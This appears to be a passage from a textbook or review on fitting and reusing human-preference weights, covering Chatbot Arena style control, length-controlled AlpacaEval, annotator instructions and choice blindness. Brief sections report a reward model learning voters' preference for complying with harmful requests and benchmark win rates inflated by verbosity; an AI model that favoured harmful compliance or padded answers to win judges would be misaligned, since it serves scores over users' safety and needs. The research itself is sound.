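These features come from separate autoencoders, so they do not match exactly across datasets. To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label 10,000 pairs from each of the five for the same 12 features. Several preferences changed sign between datasets. Informality and jokes helped an answer on Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF and PRISM. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while the dislike of informality in PRISM was the largest effect of all. Reddit users rewarded a critical stance, but Community Alignment's annotators marked it down. Direct answers and clear formatting were more consistently preferred.

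Each regression includes only one feature and length, so each estimated effect also reflects anything else correlated with that feature. For example, informal Reddit comments may also be funnier.

The features also explain some datasets much better than others. Movva and colleagues measure this with the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random pair in which people chose A above a random pair in which they chose B. Guessing gives 0.5. On Chatbot Arena, the features reach 0.700, close to the 0.716 of a reward model trained on the same votes. On HH-RLHF, they reach only 0.587, compared with 0.789 for the corresponding reward model, so the features leave out most of what decides those votes.

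The choice of outputs can create a preference, as it did in the Community Alignment dataset. Answers that emphasized environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was often irrelevant. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. The dataset's creators had prompted a model for four answers with diverse values, which put sustainability into answers even when the user hadn't asked about it. A developer who applied the sustainability weight from this dataset to questions about home insulation would penalize relevant advice.

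### Different annotators, similar predictions

Community Alignment also records who cast each vote, so Movva and colleagues could estimate separate weights for individual annotators. They assumed that these weights follow a normal distribution and estimated its mean and spread, allowing for the error in each person's estimate. The weight on prose instead of lists varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.42, while no other feature had one above 0.22. Its mean was −0.37, so annotators preferred lists on average, but under the fitted distribution 18% of them prefer prose.

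The researchers then tested whether individual weights improve predictions. They fitted common weights to the votes of less active annotators. For each more active annotator, they adjusted only the weight on prose, using up to 16 conversations, and predicted that person's other votes. The AUC rose by at most 1.1%.

A gain this small is expected because the feature is present in only 16% of pairs and the common weight has the wrong sign for 18% of people, which together affect about 3% of cases. Even in those cases, another feature may determine the vote. For most of the other annotators, the individual weight changes only the strength of the preference for lists. The 16 conversations also give only a rough estimate of each person's weight, so more data might help somewhat.

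### Length and style on Chatbot Arena

Ranking websites fit weights to style so that they can remove its influence. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena added four criteria to its Bradley–Terry model: an answer's length and its numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. The probability that people prefer A's answer becomes

σ(β_A − β_B + Σ_k γ_k z_k),

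where z_k is the difference on style criterion k and γ_k is its weight. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values before normalizing it. An extra 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). The strengths β then describe the systems at equal style.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gave new weights for the same website. It included newer models in the ranking and added emojis and emotional tone as criteria.

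| Criterion | August 2024 | August 2024, length left out | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |

Leaving out length makes the weight on lists 3.6 times as large on the same votes. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the weight on lists then includes part of the effect of length. The two full fits differ much less, with the weight on length falling by 4% and the weight on lists by about a third. Neither post gives confidence intervals, and the added criteria may account for some of the change.

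The full sets of style weights from 2024 and 2025 would also make almost the same predictions. If the four style differences were independent and normally distributed, the predictions would differ on fewer than 2% of pairs. Length has by far the largest weight in both sets, so changing the weight on lists by a third has little effect.

Including these weights still changes the ranking. Controlling for all four criteria moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. As on SummEval, removing the influence of length can also remove real differences in quality from the scores. LMSYS gives the example of a worked explanation, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

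The model gives each system its own strength, so a system that is both better and more verbose on average does not inflate the weight on length. The model estimates that weight from how votes between the same two systems vary with the difference in length between their responses. A developer can refit criterion weights the same way, with a strength for each system. If the weight on adherence then falls sharply, the original weight mostly reflected which systems were better overall.

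Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers another website, where most prompts are everyday conversation and only 12.4% are about coding. Users again favoured longer and more heavily formatted answers. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of comparisons, and those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also favoured slower answers, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. The weights for length would be hard to compare between the two websites, because Scale AI uses the plain difference in tokens and LMSYS the relative difference.

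### The length adjustment in AlpacaEval

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) adjusted an automatic judge's verdicts for answer length. AlpacaEval compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, and GPT-4 Turbo picks the winners. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic regression with terms for the model's general advantage, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length. They then set the length difference to zero and calculated the predicted win rate.

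Adjusting for length raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for an improvement was modest (p = 0.07). It also made the benchmark harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo for concise or very detailed answers, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its adjusted win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The method fits a new length weight for each model, so these results don't show that a weight fitted to one model works for another.

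Dubois and colleagues also showed how such a weight can fail. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for the few that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. In this sample, short answers lost and answers of equal length won. The regression attributed the losses to length and predicted many more wins at equal length, so adjusting for length raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on the length weight reduced this to 12.2%. The weight fit the truncated sample well but gave a wrong prediction for full-length answers, because the only ones in the sample were good.

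A less extreme change can also affect the result. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied the length requested from a version of Llama 3 8B trained to follow length instructions, and the model's adjusted win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. Part of this range may reflect real differences in quality, since a very short answer can omit something the user needs.

### A wrong weight on one kind of prompt

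The clearest test on another dataset used a reward model instead of a weighted sum. Movva and colleagues trained one on Chatbot Arena's votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It was right on 8.9% of the safety questions, where guessing would give 25%. Chatbot Arena's voters had tended to choose answers that complied with harmful requests over refusals, and the model had learned this preference.

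The researchers then reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and retrained the model. Its accuracy rose to 46.2% on the safety questions and did not change significantly on the rest of the benchmark. RewardBench 2 treats refusing a harmful request as correct, so the low score reflects a conflict between its designers' standards and the voters' choices. The original preference suits a developer who wants to predict Chatbot Arena's votes, but not one who wants a safe assistant.

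This case differs from the one about prose and lists because the preference is wrong for nearly all the relevant pairs, and those pairs make up a whole category of the test. An average over everyday prompts could have hidden the problem, so developers who reuse weights should check accuracy separately for each important kind of prompt.

### Several differences at once

Movva and colleagues' comparisons show that preferences differ between datasets, but cannot show why, because the datasets differ in several ways. The Reddit data consist of comments that people wrote, and the preferred comment needed at least ten upvotes and twice as many as the other. Chatbot Arena's visitors choose their own prompts and read answers from many models. PRISM encouraged its participants to discuss subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke is more likely to offend. Jokes may also do better on Reddit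 because people there write better ones than an AI assistant from 2022.

PRISM and Community Alignment come closest to a controlled comparison, because both gave participants the same instruction for starting conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, and the answers in a pair often differed in whether they engaged with the topic at all. In Community Alignment, where a single model wrote the answers, they differed more in the advice they gave. The choice of outputs probably explains much of this contrast between the datasets, but the participants were different too.

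A developer could separate the effect of the systems from that of the annotators by having two groups of annotators each judge the same two sets of systems, with the same prompts and instructions. This gives four sets of weights. The systems are the likely cause if the weight on smoothness is higher for the second set of systems in both groups, and the annotators are the likely cause if it is higher for the second group on both sets of systems. With 500 independent votes for each combination and unrelated criteria, the difference between two weights has a standard error of about 0.13, so the developer would often miss a change smaller than 0.25.

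### Checks before reusing the weights

Resampling whole prompts and refitting shows whether the weights differ between two test sets by more than chance would produce. Suppose the weight on adherence is 0.5 in one set and 0.3 in the other, each with a standard error of 0.1 from the resampling. The difference of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.14, so it could easily be due to chance. The developer should also count how often the refitted weights give different winners on the same new pairs. If they rarely do, the uncertainty in the weights matters little for predictions.

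Weights from two test sets are comparable only if the developer scales the scores in the same way. Suppose each point of smoothness adds 0.5 to the log-odds in both sets, but score differences have a standard deviation of 1 point in the first and 0.2 in the second. If the developer standardizes each set separately, the weights will be 0.5 and 0.1. Both fits must also use the same criteria and penalty, and they should either both use single votes or both use majorities.

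Leaving out one system tests how well the weights might work on the next model. The developer removes every pair that includes that system, refits the weights, and uses them to predict the votes on the removed pairs. The test pairs should come from prompts outside the calibration set, because otherwise the other output in each pair would have been used in the fit. If two systems are versions of the same model, the developer should remove both, because keeping one would make the test too easy.

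WorldJen's six models would allow six such tests. Each model appears in five of the 15 pairings, so each test would fit the weights to about 1,100 of the 1,653 calibration votes and check them on about 350 of the 1,043 held-out votes. The interval around each accuracy would extend at least five points either way. Every held-out vote would appear in two tests, one for each model in the pair, so the results would not be independent. The tests could still reveal a weight that depends on one model, as the weight on refusal in Hosking and colleagues' study depended on three.

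The most useful check on new data compares the old weights with equal weights and with weights refitted to the new votes. To make the comparison fair, the developer should refit the weights several times, leaving out some of the new prompts each time and predicting only the votes on those prompts. The following invented results, from a sample large enough to distinguish them, would lead to different decisions:

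| Old weights | Refitted weights | Equal weights | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 61% | Keep the old weights |
| 61% | 65% | 61% | Refit for each test set |
| 58% | 65% | 61% | Stop using the old weights, and use equal ones until there are enough votes to refit |
| 65% | 65% | 65% | Use equal weights, since fitting brings no gain |

In the case shown in the last row, a developer who only needs predictions can ignore any change in the fitted weights. But the accuracy figures are not evidence that people care more about adherence than smoothness.

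## How annotator instructions change the judgments and the weights

Different instructions can lead two groups of annotators to judge the same pairs differently, which can change the fitted weights even when the outputs and their scores stay the same. Instructions usually specify which criteria count, which one has priority, whether annotators may call a tie, and what a label such as "much better" means, and a change in any of these can affect the weights.

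### One pair under two instructions

Suppose output A scores one point higher than output B on prompt adherence and one point lower on smoothness. If the developer tells annotators to prioritize prompt adherence, the fitted weights might be 0.8 for adherence and 0.4 for smoothness. The weighted sum is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.4, and σ(0.4) is 0.60, so A gets 60% of the votes. If the developer instead tells them to prioritize natural motion and the weights become 0.4 and 0.8, the sum is −0.4 and A gets 40%, so the majority prefers B even though the outputs are the same.

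If A scored one point higher on both criteria, it would get 77% of the votes with either instruction, so changing the instruction mainly affects pairs where each option is better on one criterion. Suppose the score differences on both criteria follow a normal distribution with the same spread. The two sets of weights then give different winners on about 20% of pairs if the criteria are uncorrelated, 12% if their correlation is 0.5, and 33% if it is −0.5.

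Vague instructions can hide such differences. Suppose the developer only asks which output is better, and half of the annotators prioritize the prompt while the other half prioritize motion. Votes on the trade-off pair split evenly, and an output that leads by a point on both criteria still gets 77% of the votes. A fit to these votes gives each criterion a weight of 0.6, even though no annotator weighs the two equally.

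Allowing ties changes the size of the weights. Suppose each annotator's impression of a pair is the weighted sum plus random noise, and annotators call a tie when that impression is close to zero. If they would call a tie on about a quarter of evenly matched pairs, A gets 62% of the non-tied votes in the example, compared with 60% when everyone has to choose. Compared with forced choices, dropping the ties makes the weights about 25% larger, and counting each tie as half a vote for each output makes them about 6% smaller.

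Neither method changes the predicted winners here. But if the developer tells annotators to call a tie whenever both outputs satisfy the prompt, dropping the ties removes most of the pairs that differ only in style, so the remaining votes contain little evidence about how much style matters.

When a fit counts confident votes more, as WorldJen's did, the definition of a confidence label such as "much better" can change which output the fit favors, even if annotators make the same choices. Suppose 60 annotators choose A for its adherence to the prompt and 40 choose B for its smoothness. If "much better" means that the other output failed to follow the prompt, the votes for A might count three times and the votes for B once, so A's weighted share would be 180/220, or 82%. If "much better" means that the other output has jerky motion, the votes for B might count three times and the votes for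 A once, so A's share would be 60/180, or 33%.

### How the question changes the weights

In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), the psychologists Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic argued that the weight people give each attribute depends on how they have to answer. They compared choice, where people pick one of two options, with matching, where people fill in a missing value to make the options equally attractive. The attribute people considered more important tended to count for more when they chose than when they matched.

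For example, suppose output A scores one point higher than output B on adherence, and a researcher asks how much higher B would have to score on smoothness for the two to be equally good. Someone who answers 1.5 points should prefer B if it scores two points higher on smoothness. But if the researcher only asks which output is better, the same person may choose A, because adherence matters more to them. So the weights people state, as the thesis supervisors did in Gursahaney and colleagues' survey, may differ from the weights that best predict their choices.

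A smaller change in the question can also matter. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to different wordings and refitted a model to each group's answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on human judgments such as votes. The participants learned how a vehicle earns and loses points on a grid, then compared pairs of short routes.

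In a simple version of the task, each move costs one point, a coin earns one and the destination earns 50. Suppose two routes start seven moves from the destination. Route A goes three moves away from it and collects two coins, for a total of −1. The vehicle is then ten moves from the destination, so it can still earn 50 − 10 = 40 points. Route B goes three moves towards the destination and collects nothing, for a total of −3, but the vehicle can still earn 46. The preference for A then depends on

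(−1 − (−3)) + w × (40 − 46) = 2 − 6w,

where w is the weight people give to the vehicle's final position. If they count only the points earned on the route, w is 0 and A is better by two. If they count the final position in full, w is 1 and B is better by four. The preferred route changes when w passes one third.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether each wording moved people's answers closer to a chosen rule than the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" did. They did not estimate w, but when each move always has the same result, the rules they compared correspond to w = 0 and w = 1. In a second experiment, they added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could have a bad outcome.

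| Question | Setting | Intended effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Fixed rules | Count only the points earned on the route | Small but statistically significant shift |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Fixed rules | Judge the decisions, which here also means counting the final position | Shift not significant |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Random tunnels | Judge the decisions and ignore luck | Shift not significant |
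| "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Random tunnels | Count the points earned and the final position, including luck | Shift not significant, but a significant shift towards judging the decisions |

The last question changed people's answers in a way the researchers didn't intend, so a developer can't assume that a new wording will have its intended effect. The evidence is limited because each group had only nine or ten people. The tests also compared individual answers, which makes a difference between a few people's habits look more certain than it is.

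The researchers then learned a new scoring of the grid from each group's answers and checked how often it led to nearly optimal routes. With fixed rules, both reworded questions led to such routes more often than the neutral one, but with tunnels the results were mixed. This comparison shows that wording can affect what a model learns, but it doesn't measure how much each weight changed.

Training had a stronger effect than a single question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to calculate one of the two totals, with ten people per group, and each group's answers moved significantly towards the rule it had learned. In a new task with different rewards, people trained to count only the points on the route still did so. Training in the harder calculation, which includes the final position, had no significant effect there, and the researchers suspect that it tired people out. Annotators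 who have to apply a long list of rules to unfamiliar material may have the same difficulty.

### Annotation guidelines for AI outputs

Studies of AI annotation have used more realistic material, but usually changed more than the wording. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared three set-ups while building reward models at the company Skywork AI. The same annotators labelled a different set of pairs in each set-up:

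- In the simplest set-up, they saw only the conversation and the two answers.
- In the next, they also saw notes that language models had written about each pair, including the qualities a user would want and a guideline for choosing the better answer.
- In the full protocol, they also followed detailed rules for different kinds of task and could use search engines and language models. They had to search the web when a task involved checking facts.

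The researchers then used the labels to improve a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks. The score rose by 0.4 points with the simplest set-up, 1.1 with the notes and 3.2 with the full protocol. Before the comparison, models trained on the three sets of pairs had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the notes' 0.7-point advantage over the simplest set-up could largely reflect the choice of pairs. The full protocol's advantage is too large to explain that way, but the protocol combined rules with tools, so the study does not isolate the effect of the rules.

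A higher benchmark average also does not mean that the labels are closer to what users prefer, because many of the benchmarks test whether a model recognizes correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on each of many datasets. The model trained on about 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes was the best at predicting other votes from that website, scoring 69.4, but it averaged 61.7 across all the benchmarks. A model trained on all the datasets together averaged 68.9 but scored 65.5 on the Arena votes.

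The finished Skywork model did well on both measures, scoring 77.3 on the Arena votes and averaging 85.8. A model can therefore predict users' votes well even when its annotators follow detailed guidelines. But the developers trained this model on 26 million pairs and had people verify fewer than 500,000, so its scores are weak evidence of the guidelines' effect.

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) revised their annotator instructions while building *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test set for models that judge answers to questions about images, but they had no control group. Three annotators judged whether each answer was correct and which answer in a pair was better. In early trials, some annotators marked doubtful points as errors, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers therefore told the annotators to look only for major errors, including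 serious omissions.

The share of unanimous judgments about correctness rose from 0.61 to 0.75. When three annotators split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three pairs still agrees, so pairwise agreement rose from about 74% to 83%. For comparisons between answers, the share of cases without disagreement rose from 0.63 to 0.75. The revision is a plausible cause, but the annotators may also have improved with practice, or the later material may have been easier.

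### Why higher agreement is not enough

Higher agreement does not show that the instructions capture what users want. A developer could make annotators agree almost perfectly by telling them to choose the longer answer. The fitted weight on length would be very large and the others close to zero, even if users hated long answers. The revised instructions for Multimodal RewardBench are much more sensible, but they narrow the question annotators answer. If users do care about many small mistakes, annotators who ignore those mistakes will agree with each other more often but predict users' choices less well.

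Inter-annotator agreement can also stay almost the same when the weights change a lot. In the earlier example, telling all annotators to prioritize the prompt changes the weights from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.4. On the trade-off pair, A's share of the votes rises from 50% to 60%, but agreement rises only from 50% to 52%.

Removing annotators can also raise agreement, and it may change the result. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check whether annotators' answers are preferences before combining them. People may answer without having an opinion, form one on the spot, or interpret the same question differently. In an analysis of two datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The reversals show that the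 inconsistent annotators did not simply add random noise, but the remaining annotators were not necessarily right, because a consistent annotator may consistently misunderstand the question.

### A stated criterion can reverse a choice

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), Pitis, Xiao and colleagues built a dataset to test whether models change their choice when the criterion changes. They had GPT-4 Turbo write two answers to the same prompt and two criteria that each favoured a different answer. One prompt asked for an essay about why pineapple belongs on pizza. An answer about vitamins and the topping's history wins if the criterion is nutritional and historical facts, and an answer about sales wins if the criterion is economic impact.

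In a check of 100 samples, people agreed with the intended choice 97% of the time when they saw a short criterion, and 95% when they saw a description of the user's situation instead. This is strong evidence that a criterion can determine the answer. But the researchers designed the pairs to have this property, so the study doesn't show how often changing ordinary instructions would reverse a vote on ordinary outputs.

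Without the criterion, no proxy could do better than chance on these pairs, because each answer is correct half the time. With it, Llama 3 70B Instruct was right on 92.5% of them. But models sometimes did not follow a criterion that conflicted with their usual preferences. Pitis and colleagues told several models to favour bad answers and tested them on Chatbot Arena pairs. GPT-4 Turbo still chose the answer that people had preferred 39% of the time, and a smaller reward model did so 65% of the time. Newer models may follow criteria better, but a developer who copies new annotator instructions into the judge model's prompt still has to check that the model's choices change too.

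### What annotators' explanations can show

Developers sometimes ask annotators to explain their votes, partly to check that they followed the instructions. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how far these explanations can be trusted. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, after they had chosen an answer, Wu showed them the other one on the next page, described it as their choice, and asked why they had preferred it. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for failing to notice such a swap.

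Participants reported only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. Some explained in detail why the answer they had rejected was better. One person had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Explanations of swapped choices were about as long as explanations of unswapped ones and took about as long to write.

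The experiment shows that a convincing explanation is weak evidence that an annotator applied the stated criteria when voting. The 91% figure is not the share of votes that are arbitrary, because participants saw only one answer and could not compare it with the one they had chosen. Some may also have noticed a swap but said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, either in their explanations or in a later questionnaire. Wu gave everyone the same instructions, so the experiment did not test whether clearer ones would help.

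Checking the proxy's accuracy may not reveal such problems either. When Wu randomly swapped a tenth of the training labels, a reward model's accuracy on unchanged test labels fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Random swaps mostly weaken a preference without reversing it. A change in instructions can reverse preferences on trade-off pairs, but the proxy may look just as accurate as before if the developer collects the test votes under the same new instructions.

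### A test with two wordings

None of these annotation studies randomized the wording and then compared the weights criterion by criterion. A developer could do this by giving each of two wordings to a random half of the annotators and having both halves judge the same pairs. The outputs and their scores are then identical, and any systematic difference between the votes comes from the wording. The developer fits one model to all the votes:

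P(A preferred) = σ(Σ_d (w_d + v_d g) x_d).

Here g is 0 for votes under the old wording and 1 for votes under the new one. The weight w_d applies under the old wording, and v_d is how much the new wording changes it. Statisticians call v_d an interaction between the wording and the score difference.

With 500 independent votes per wording and uncorrelated, standardized criteria, the change in a weight has a standard error of about 0.13. A change has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 0.35, to have an 80% chance of being detected. If the other criteria explain 75% of a criterion's variance, the standard error doubles and the detectable change is about 0.7.

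These figures assume that each vote is close to 50/50. The weights in the example at the start of the section are large enough to make many votes more predictable, which raises the standard errors a little. The test would detect the change from 0.8 to 0.4 about 80% of the time.

The number of annotators also matters, because each annotator sees only one wording. Suppose the weight people give a criterion varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.4. If ten people per wording cast 50 votes each, chance differences between the two groups raise the standard error of the change from 0.13 to about 0.22, and the smallest detectable change from 0.35 to about 0.6. With 100 people per wording casting five votes each, the smallest detectable change is about 0.4. Having every annotator use both wordings would remove most of this problem, but people might remember the first instructions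 while applying the second.

With many criteria, some changes will look significant by chance. If the wording has no effect and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one change passes the usual 5% threshold is about 56% for 16 criteria, the number in WorldJen. The developer should either name the criteria of interest in advance or start with a single test of whether all the changes are zero.

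An increase in every weight may mean only that the new wording is clearer. If fewer annotators choose at random, weights of 0.8 and 0.4 might become 1.0 and 0.5 without changing the predicted winners. To check for this, the developer can fit a second model in which the new wording multiplies all the weights by the same factor. If the model that lets each weight change separately predicts left-out votes no better, there is little reason to think that the annotators' priorities have changed.

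### The dispute over detailed instructions

One argument for detailed instructions is that annotators always judge by some standard, and a written one is easier to examine. Yasunaga and colleagues printed their final instructions, so readers can see that the definition of a "reasoning error" mistakenly describes accurate reasoning with a consistent answer. Annotators probably understood what the researchers meant.

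Published instructions also let outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what its developers asked annotators to reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that companies' secrecy currently makes this comparison impossible for industrial models.

Written descriptions of what counts as better also helped Liu and colleagues avoid mixing pairs with opposite preferences. When they mixed such pairs in early experiments, their reward models tended to learn irrelevant patterns such as text format. They describe these experiments as preliminary and left them out of their main results.

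One objection to detailed instructions is that they replace users' preferences with the designer's. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol gives annotators less flexibility and may miss minority preferences. When people judged pairs again without language-model tools, they matched the protocol's labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Some of the mismatches are surely ordinary inconsistency or mistakes that the tools would have caught, but on subjective pairs some may reflect real preferences that the guidelines overrode. Annotators also discarded pairs they could not decide on, so the labels provide less information about close cases.

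Votes that follow the instructions more closely can be less useful. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to compare routes only by the points earned, the votes matched that rule better, but the scoring learned from those votes produced poor routes. The researchers attribute this to the rule itself, because votes that follow it do not always contain enough information to recover the correct scoring.

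Which view is right depends partly on what the proxy is for. A developer who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests is setting a standard that Chatbot Arena's voters did not share. Detailed instructions are appropriate in that case, and the resulting weights describe how annotators apply the standard. If the developer instead wants to predict which output users will prefer, the instructions are useful only if they improve that prediction, which the developer can check.

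The check needs votes from users who were asked only which output they prefer. The developer compares how well the weights from each set of instructions predict those votes. If users' own weights are 0.8 and 0.4 and the alternative is 0.4 and 0.8, the users' weights will correctly predict about 58% of votes on pairs where the two sets of weights predict different winners. Detecting this advantage with 80% probability takes about 280 such pairs with one vote each. If the developer picked pairs at random and the criteria were uncorrelated, it would take more than 1,300 pairs.
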